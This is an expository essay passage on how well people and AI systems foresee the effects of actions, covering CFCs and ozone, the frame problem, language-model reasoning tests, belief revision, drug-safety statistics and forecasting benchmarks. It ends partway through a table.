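Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, and a leak could kill a family in their sleep. In the late 1920s Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne, chemists working for General Motors, looked for a safer gas. According to Invention & Technology, they tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties. Dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon, did well on all of them. It became the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) used in refrigerators. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of the American Chemical Society and put out a candle with his breath.

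*Fluorocarbon Toxicity* describes how Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, tested refrigerants on animals. Its researchers put groups of 12 guinea pigs in a chamber of gas and took out three survivors at a time, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. They watched the animals or examined their organs over the next two to ten days. The early tests imitated the short, heavy exposure a householder, repairman or firefighter might face. These were sensible tests for the harms people had in mind, and CFCs were much safer in a kitchen than sulphur dioxide.

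In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published an answer to a different question, which was where the gas goes after it leaks. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the Earth from much of that light:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

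The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat both reactions, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The stability that made the gas harmless to guinea pigs also let it last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

Merton's warning applies here, since saying that Midgley would have foreseen this if he had known enough explains nothing. Much of the missing knowledge was available early. The physicist Sydney Chapman explained in 1930 how sunlight makes ozone, and by the mid-1930s chemists had studied in the laboratory how chlorine speeds up ozone's breakdown. Measuring a CFC in the open air was harder, because it needed the very sensitive detector that James Lovelock invented in the 1950s. He didn't publish measurements of one over the Atlantic until 1973. Still, anyone who knew that nothing destroyed the gas could have worked out from sales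 figures that it must be building up.

So in 1930, probably nobody could have forecast how much ozone would disappear, but someone could have given a rough warning that the gas would collect somewhere. Nobody had much reason to ask where it would go while only a few refrigerators contained it. By the late 1960s, factories were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, and someone should already have asked. Yet Lovelock and his co-authors later wrote that the gases they had measured posed "no conceivable hazard". The following year, Molina and Rowland proposed that these gases could destroy ozone.

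### Predicting a discovery

Popper, who argued that no machine can fully foresee its own future, also argued that nobody can foresee the future of science. The main steps, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), are:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

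He was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to have found the laws of history. (Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx only described tendencies, in which case the argument may miss him.)

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose a chemist in 1930 had predicted that in 1974 two people would discover that chlorine from refrigerators destroys ozone. She would already have needed the idea to make this prediction, and if she also had good grounds for it, she would have made the discovery herself, 44 years early. She could have made a lucky guess, but a guess without grounds isn't a prediction by rational methods.

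The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that there will be one. A chemist in 1930 could safely have predicted that some new industrial chemical would have a harmful effect that nobody suspected. The argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of social trends that hardly depend on new science. For example, the number of 60-year-olds in 20 years depends mostly on how many 40-year-olds there are now. Popper accepted this, and said that his argument applied only as far as new knowledge influences the outcome.

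It also matters whether the harm depends on a discovery. CFCs would have destroyed ozone whether or not any chemist noticed, so Popper's argument doesn't make that harm unpredictable. It applies better to harms that only a later invention makes possible. For example, if a council had put photographs of its street parties online in 1998, a violent man could have used face-recognition software 20 years later to find out where his former wife had moved. Engineers were already working on such software in 1998, so even this harm wasn't completely unpredictable, but few councillors would have thought of it.

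### Knowing what to ignore

Someone trying to think of every harm also faces the opposite difficulty, because nearly everything she could think about is irrelevant. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a version of this problem in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in formal logic. To prove that a person could make a phone call, they had to state that looking up a number tells him the number. They also had to state that he still has a telephone after looking it up, because logic alone doesn't guarantee it. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts, they might need $mn$ statements that an action leaves a fact unchanged, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000 of them. They called this the frame problem.

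Logicians later found ways to avoid writing all this out, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) notes. One is to assume that nothing changes except what the rules specify. This works well in a small, fully described world, but the rules must cover every change an action makes, and nobody can assume that they do for a new road or a new gas.

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the difficulty goes well beyond logic. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. When the bomb goes off, this robot has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot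 to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room, picking out thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

The third robot still has to examine each consequence to dismiss it. If it knew a million facts and spent a thousandth of a second on each, it would need nearly 17 minutes. People mostly don't examine the colour of the walls at all. They rely on cues, such as what went wrong last time, to bring a few things to mind. This is quick, but it will sometimes leave out something that matters. Refrigerants had killed people through fire and poisoning, so Midgley and Henne tested whether theirs was flammable or toxic, but they apparently never considered the stratosphere.

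### Walking to the car wash

Language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, don't need anyone to give them 100,000 statements about telephones, and they don't get stuck outside the room. They answer in seconds and usually raise sensible considerations, but they are still unreliable at picking out the one that matters.

In February 2026 a question spread online: should you walk or drive to get your car washed if the car wash is only 50 metres away? Wunderlich (2026) put it to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five answered correctly in repeated trials. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the question draws attention to the short distance. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a clean modern example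 of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is.

A language model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks that were impossible for an everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to make each task look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues kept tasks that had made a model fail, so this score doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. When they asked some of the models about the missing fact without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. One model, GLM-5.1, identified the problem but went ahead anyway in 44 percent of the tasks.

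A model can also get the car wash right for a bad reason, such as "drive" sounding like the safer answer. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removed the hidden obstacle and reversed the right answer. All ten models they tested responded as if there were an obstacle when there was none, in 12 to 39 percent of trials. Human raters did this 10 percent of the time, though this comparison favors them because their ratings also helped to select the scenarios. The models rarely missed most kinds of real obstacle, but missed about 27 percent of those resembling the car wash, where some object has to be present. Overall, the best model did about as well as the raters.

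A model asked for the side effects of a plan could therefore miss a harm or give many irrelevant warnings. Instructions to reason more carefully give mixed results. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), one model answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a template for step-by-step reasoning. When the same template was part of a longer set of instructions, the model's success rate was between 0 and 30 percent. Li and colleagues tried three instructions to reason more carefully on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped the model tell real obstacles from absent ones.

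More capable models generally did better on Wu and colleagues' tasks, so later ones may make fewer of these mistakes. A model can also list a hundred possible harms in a minute for a person to sort through, which makes up for some of its unreliability. But these tests only cover facts that everyone knows, so they can't show whether a model would have thought of the ozone layer in 1930.

### Leaving room for something else

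A forecaster who suspects that her list of outcomes has gaps can add an entry called "something else". In the earlier expected-value example, the road was worth £24 million on average. Suppose the council gives "something else" a credence of 5 percent and shrinks the other probabilities to make room. If $v$ is the average value of these unnamed outcomes in millions of pounds, the road's expected value is now

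$$0.95 \times 24 + 0.05v = 22.8 + 0.05v.$$

The road is worth building unless $v$ is below −456. The council can easily calculate this threshold, but it has no way to tell whether outcomes it can't name would cost more or less than £456 million. Evidence about such outcomes is also hard to use. Cracks in an embankment are evidence that a slip is more likely because slips often follow cracks, but nobody can say how often "something else" follows them.

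Another difficulty arises when somebody identifies the new possibility. The standard rule for learning from evidence, called conditionalisation, removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, but it can't add a possibility. If a council was certain that one of its three listed outcomes would happen, it gave every other outcome a probability of zero, which conditionalisation can't raise.

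Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should shrink but keep the same proportions to one another. If $P$ is the old probability and $P'$ the new one, then for any two of the old possibilities $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The council gave its outcomes 60, 30 and 10 percent. If it now thinks of a disastrous flood in the underpass and gives that 20 percent, the others fall to 48, 24 and 8 percent. The rule doesn't determine the 20 percent, though. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point this out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* and add a further assumption that narrows down the new probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

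Karni and Vierø (2016) went on to model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. They act as if they gave these discoveries a probability and a value, much like the council's 5 percent and its $v$. The model describes how cautious somebody is about the unknown, but it can't determine how cautious the council should be.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, find the 2013 rule compelling under its advocates' assumptions but deny that rationality requires it in general. Following it seems wrong in some cases. Suppose an engineer finds that cracks appeared all along the new road within a single week. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that moving ground caused them and a 30 percent chance that a badly laid surface did, since she can't see how a bad surface would crack so fast. A colleague then remarks that a lorry carrying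 a wind turbine might have used the road. She has no evidence that one did, but she can now see how a bad surface could have cracked in a week. It would be reasonable for her to move towards even odds, but the rule would keep her at seven to three.

A defender of the rule could reply that the engineer has also learned an ordinary fact, how well a bad surface would explain the cracks, and should treat it as separate evidence. But she would then have to separate what she believed before from what came with the new idea, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness blurs this boundary. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save part of the rule by having people first work out how the new possibility fits in with the old ones, and only then assign probabilities.

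None of these rules would have helped Midgley, because they apply only once somebody has thought of the new possibility or suspects that there is one. (What people ought to do about harms they can't name is partly a moral question.)

### When nothing goes wrong in 3,000 people

Testing can turn up harms that nobody thought of. If a drug gives people a rash, they will complain about it whether or not the researchers expected rashes. But rare harms may not show up during the test.

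If a drug harms a proportion $p$ of the people who take it, the chance that none of $n$ participants comes to harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest risk that remains plausible after a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the resulting formula, which for large $n$ is very close to three divided by $n$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

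The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Doctors call this the rule of three.

| Participants, none harmed | Upper limit on the risk | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 0 | 5% |

A trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases of a harm can't rule out that the drug harms one person in 1,000, because about one in 20 trials of that size would include no cases by chance. At that rate, the drug would harm about 1,000 of every million people who took it. The main trials behind drug approvals typically enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

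The rule also assumes that somebody would recognise the harm. Suppose 1 percent of people would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.1 percent. Researchers would expect 33 heart attacks among 3,000 people on the drug and 30 among 3,000 on a dummy pill, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The added risk is one in 1,000, the same as in the table, but this trial would be very unlikely to detect it.

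*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm, as well as how many people they studied. A harm that takes ten years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size. Underwriters' Laboratories could have tested a million guinea pigs without learning anything about ozone, because that harm didn't occur in the animals.

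### What turns up after a drug is approved

Medicine has unusually good records of harms that testing missed, so a drug regulator can use them to estimate the probability of "something else". Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017; abstract in the PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had a new safety problem. These drugs had 123 such problems, which led to 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements. For half of the affected drugs, the first problem came more than 4.2 years after approval.

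Somebody had probably thought of many of these harms before approval. *Fluorocarbon*-style surprises are hard to separate from the rest, but two studies give a rough idea. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, only 5 of 19 new boxed warnings concerned a risk that the drug's label hadn't already mentioned. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed the official risk plans for a set of drugs in Japan for eight years after approval. The plans gained 43 confirmed risks, 14 of which had first been listed as potential risks, either at the start or later. The other 29 were new entries, though the companies may have considered and rejected some of them. Drugs approved for further uses during those years gained more new concerns than the rest.

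A newer count gives a higher rate. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them, or 69 percent. Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which made up most of the actions, so the higher rate doesn't mean that drugs have become twice as dangerous since Downing's study. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning.

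Mooghali and colleagues also found more safety actions for drugs where the FDA had required follow-up studies to include safety analyses. Of the 13 drugs with this requirement, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have set the requirement for drugs that already looked riskier. But the researchers suggest that active monitoring may make harms easier to detect, and if so, some of the other drugs probably have undiscovered harms.

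## How accurately do people and AI systems predict the effects of actions?

Drug records show how often testing misses a harm, but not how accurately anyone predicts the effects they do think of. Researchers have measured this accuracy in several fields, for both people and AI systems. Their tests cover three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is forecasting an event, such as how many vehicles will use the High Street next year. The second is forecasting the effect of an action, such as how many fewer vehicles will use the High Street because of the new road. The third is naming the road's side effects without being told which ones to consider.

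Skill at one prediction task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Someone can predict next year's traffic accurately by extrapolating from last year's, without knowing how the road affected it. It is also possible to estimate every effect on the council's list correctly and still miss the petrol station, which isn't on the list.

### Predicting a child's life at 15

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone can predict events in individual lives. It used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues describe the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from each child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15:

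- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit, or persistence;
- how much material hardship the household faced;
- whether the household went through an eviction;
- whether the child's main carer lost a job;
- whether that carer took part in job training.

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen. In all, 160 teams sent in valid entries. The score was

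$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to child $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The formula squares the errors, which makes the predictions look better than they were. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89 percent, of the error from predicting the average for every child. For a score of 0.05, it was 97 percent.

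The organisers also built a simple benchmark with only four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married), and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome. The best entries, some of which used sophisticated machine learning, were only slightly more accurate than the benchmark. Different methods also tended to predict poorly for the same families.

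### Errors that more data can't fix

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They also split a model's error into two parts. Let $x$ be everything the data record about a child, $m(x)$ the average outcome among all children with that same record, and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. Then the average squared error for these children is

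$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid x\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - m(x))^2 \mid x\right] + (m(x) - f(x))^2.$$

The first term on the right is the irreducible error. It comes from differences between children who look identical in the data, so no model using those data can remove it. The other term is the learning error, which arises because the model hasn't found the right average.

Suppose four teenagers have identical records but grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and a model predicts 2.8 for each of them. Its average squared error is 0.665. A perfect model would predict their mean, 3.0, and still be wrong about all four, with an average squared error of 0.625. That much of the error is irreducible, and the remaining 0.04 is learning error.

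Irreducible error can have several causes. If a girl's father dies when she is 12, no survey at age nine could have recorded it. If her grandmother tutors her every evening, a survey could have recorded that, but perhaps nobody asked, or the family gave a vague or mistaken answer. A better survey could remove some of the error, so "irreducible" means only that the error can't be reduced with these data.

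Learning error shrinks with more families or better methods. It may have been substantial in the Challenge, because the data had about three times as many variables as families, and a model can easily find chance patterns in such data. We can't tell from the scores how much of the error was of each kind. Researchers similarly couldn't tell whether errors in GraphCast, the weather model, came from bad data or a bad model.

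A council rarely needs to predict one child's grades. It is more likely to want the average effect of a policy on many children, and individual errors partly cancel in an average. If grades vary with a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely values spread around their mean), the best teams' typical error was about 0.89. For the average of 1,000 children with independent errors, the corresponding figure is

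$$\frac{0.89}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.03.$$

A recession would hit many families at once, so errors in predictions about them wouldn't be independent and wouldn't cancel out when averaged. Averaging also doesn't help a model that makes the same mistake about everyone. Still, the canceling of independent errors explains how researchers can fail to predict individual lives and yet, as some later experiments suggest, predict average effects fairly well.

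### Wars, elections and the years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring forecasts of world events, and helped to identify a group of unusually accurate people known as superforecasters. Forecasts of more distant events tend to be less accurate. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

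Accuracy falls faster with time for some subjects than for others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, on subjects chosen because they change slowly and seldom. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national boundaries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers' reply to commentators, calls the nuclear result a surprise, because specialists could still separate the countries that would acquire weapons from those that wouldn't as far as 25 years ahead.

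Rare events need this kind of scoring. If five countries in 100 acquire nuclear weapons, someone who predicts that none will is right 95 percent of the time without identifying any of the five. A useful forecaster would give those five higher probabilities than the rest.

Other 25-year forecasts may be less accurate than the nuclear ones. A researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, looked for systematic studies of old long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. A rigorous new study of ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years. Road appraisals look 30 to 60 years ahead, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately that far.

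### Have AI systems caught up?

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents, and others come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Each forecast gets a Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to an event and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not it happens.

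Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points, or about a year's progress. It extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026, with an uncertainty range from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

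"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the observed direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results can't rule out either equal accuracy or a modest difference. The institute considers them more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

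The human side of the comparison is also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and they share no questions with the latest models. It has to adjust the scores for how difficult each set of questions was, a method that it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.)

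Its other main objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. On some questions the forecaster sees the current market price, which is already a good forecast, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous analysis *The copier line*, found that none of 527 entrants clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of entrants. But the superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so this doesn't show that people add something to the market price that AI systems can't.

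A newer contest avoided relying on old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, answer the same questions as AI systems in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten.

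By late 2026 the best AI systems were probably about as good as the best people at short-range questions with clear answers, though the ForecastBench comparison alone is weak evidence for this. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Some experts think a single mistake made many related forecasts wrong together. Others suspect that starting from base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly when a field is changing this fast.

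### If the road opens

A forecast of an event doesn't show what anyone could do to change it. The next step is to ask conditional questions, such as "If the road opens, will the High Street shops be doing well in two years?" Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In late 2026, the institute's experts thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they hadn't yet finished a new test.

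Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not give the road's effect. Suppose there are 100 towns, half of them growing and half shrinking. Roads get built in 40 of the growing towns and ten of the shrinking ones. Shops do well in 80 percent of growing towns and 30 percent of shrinking towns, whether or not there is a new road. The share of towns where shops do well is then

$$\frac{40 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.3}{50} = 70\%$$

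among towns with a road, and

$$\frac{10 \times 0.8 + 40 \times 0.3}{50} = 40\%$$

among towns without one. A forecaster who gives 70 percent for "if the road opens" and 40 percent for "if it doesn't" is exactly right about both, but the road has no effect on the shops. It is only a sign that the town is growing.

The forecaster could avoid this mistake by answering separately for growing and shrinking towns. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 cases, far too many for a person to think about but not for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though according to Astral Codex Ten no study has examined how well it works. Checking is difficult because nobody can observe the same town both with and without the road. The institute's researchers are therefore using a computer strategy game called Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and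 see what happens. The game is easier to forecast than the world, but it could show whether a system that predicts events well also predicts effects well.

Randomised experiments are another way to check forecasts. Chance decides who gets a programme, so the people who get it are on average the same at the start as those who don't, and the later difference between the two groups is an estimate of the programme's effect. Researchers can collect forecasts before the experiment ends and compare them with this estimate.

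### What experts expect from experiments

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from a website where social scientists post their studies before the results are known. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. These received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in a subject were no more accurate about it than other academics. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. A council would naturally ask a confident specialist for advice, so it may not get the most accurate forecast.

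DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that some people were consistently better forecasters than others, so giving those people's forecasts more weight improves accuracy. Since people overestimate effects, shrinking the forecasts towards zero also helps. For example, if past forecasts averaged 10 points and past effects averaged 6, a new forecast of 5 points might become 3.

### Asking a model to play the participants

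AI systems can also forecast an experiment's results by simulating its participants' responses. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to simulate how people would respond to each version of the survey. They calculated each predicted effect as the difference between the simulated answers to different versions.

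An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects. GPT-4 was as accurate as human forecasters or more so. Some of the results might have been in its training data, but that data ended before many of the studies came out, so memorization probably can't explain all of its success.

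Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. Suppose three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, but the squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, the same as if the model had predicted zero every time.

Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, using the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.81, but the total squared error was only 10 percent lower than if GPT-4 had always predicted zero. When they rescaled the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the error was 66 percent lower than if it had always predicted zero. This is roughly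 what would happen if GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as they should have been. A forecaster who knows about this tendency can correct for it, much as DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink human forecasts.

### A prediction that matches by default

Researchers often say that a simulation works if its effect matches the human one to within some margin. Shao and colleagues show that this can be a very easy test. Let $b$ be the effect among people, $s$ its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is) and $\delta$ the margin. In the usual statistical test, a prediction of exactly zero counts as a match whenever

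$$|b| + 1.645\,s < \delta.$$

If the margin is 0.20 SD and an experiment finds an effect of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, the left-hand side is about 0.12 for a prediction of zero. Someone who knew nothing about the experiment could therefore pass by predicting zero, so passing is not evidence of skill. If the effect is 0.30 SD, passing is some evidence of skill, because a prediction of zero would fail and a prediction of 0.28 with little noise of its own would pass.

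GPT-4 matched the human result in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Shao and colleagues compared this with a simulation that ignores the experiment completely and produces random noise around zero, with as much noise as GPT-4's own predictions:

| Would predicting zero have matched? | Comparisons | GPT-4 matched | Expected from noise around zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 72 | 42 | about 60 |
| No | 84 | 16 | 1.6 |
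| Total | 156 | 58 | 61.4 |

Across all the results, GPT-4 did no better than noise. But of the 84 results where predicting zero would have failed, it matched 16, ten times as many as noise would have, so its predictions clearly reflected something about how people respond. It failed to match the other 68, though some were so imprecise that even a very good prediction could have failed. These analyses were exploratory, and the counts depend on the choice of margin.

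The same paper reports a new test of a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one of the original experiments, researchers told some of 4,003 Americans that 79 percent of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. The message had almost no effect on what people intended to do, both in the experiment (0.007 standard deviations, or SD) and in Sonnet's simulation (0.028 SD). But it changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD, while the simulated change was only 0.065 SD, about a fifth as much. Anybody who checked only the main outcome would have missed this underestimate. Sonnet identified the experiment every time the researchers asked about it, although it never reproduced the 79 percent figure in the formal check.

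Groups were even harder to predict. In another experiment, the five people in each group knew different facts about a decision, and groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without one. When language models simulated the groups, the facilitator increased the number of facts mentioned by 1.0 with Sonnet and 1.4 with Qwen, but reduced it by 1.8 with Mistral. Sonnet's simulated people shared facts so readily that they mentioned 27 of the 30 without a facilitator, which left too little room for an increase as large as the real one.

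### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

A close match between simulated and real answers, which can be checked without running the experiment, is poor evidence that the simulated effects are right. Suppose people average 50 points on a scale without a message and 52 with it, while a simulation gives 48 and 54. Each simulated average is within two points of the real one, but the simulated effect is 6 points instead of 2. A simulation can also get both averages badly wrong and the effect right, because errors of the same size and direction cancel, as they do in paired traffic forecasts.

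In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured how accurately three language models predicted people's answers and the effects of interventions on those answers. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policies and behavior. On a 100-point scale, the models' simulated answers for each participant were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regressions fitted to real data. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

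Making the models' answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. Giving each model examples from similar real participants produced the most realistic answers, but for Claude 3 Haiku it raised the error in the predicted effect on people's actions from 8 points to 44. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory produced the best estimates of effects, but a researcher choosing the method with the most realistic answers would not have picked it.

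The models were least accurate at predicting actions, apparently because they overestimated how often people who say they care also act. The correlation between climate beliefs and actions was only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 in one model's simulated answers and 0.75 when that model was given the theory-based instructions. Li and Ji used small, cheap models well behind the best available in 2026, so the size of these errors may be out of date, but the arithmetic behind the warning still holds for better models.

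### Predicting a study from its plan

A model can also estimate an effect directly, without running a simulation. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six language models to predict the results of economics studies from the plans that researchers had registered before running them. Nearly all of the studies were randomised experiments, on subjects such as tutoring software, help for jobseekers and the payment of crowdworkers. She removed questions that didn't clearly match a published result, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

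Memorised results are a serious concern here, and Vivalt took several precautions:

1. She used only papers that first appeared in 2026, and tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's data ended in April 2026, so it faced 862 questions from 21 papers that appeared from May onwards.
2. She searched talks, abstracts, authors' websites and news reports for earlier mentions of the results, and dropped any paper with one.
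3. The models had no access to the internet, and had to report any result they recognised. They recognised none in the papers she kept, but did recognise some in papers she had dropped.
4. She checked what happened if she removed the papers that each model had predicted best, in case it had seen them. The models still did better than a simple benchmark, even with up to half of the papers gone.

Half of Astra's predictions were within 0.053 SD of the published effect. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience, such as finding a job, this is an error of less than three percentage points. But most effects in economics are small, so small errors are easy to achieve, and the important comparison is again with very simple forecasts. For the papers from May onwards, the average squared errors were:

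| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The five other models | 0.023 to 0.030 |
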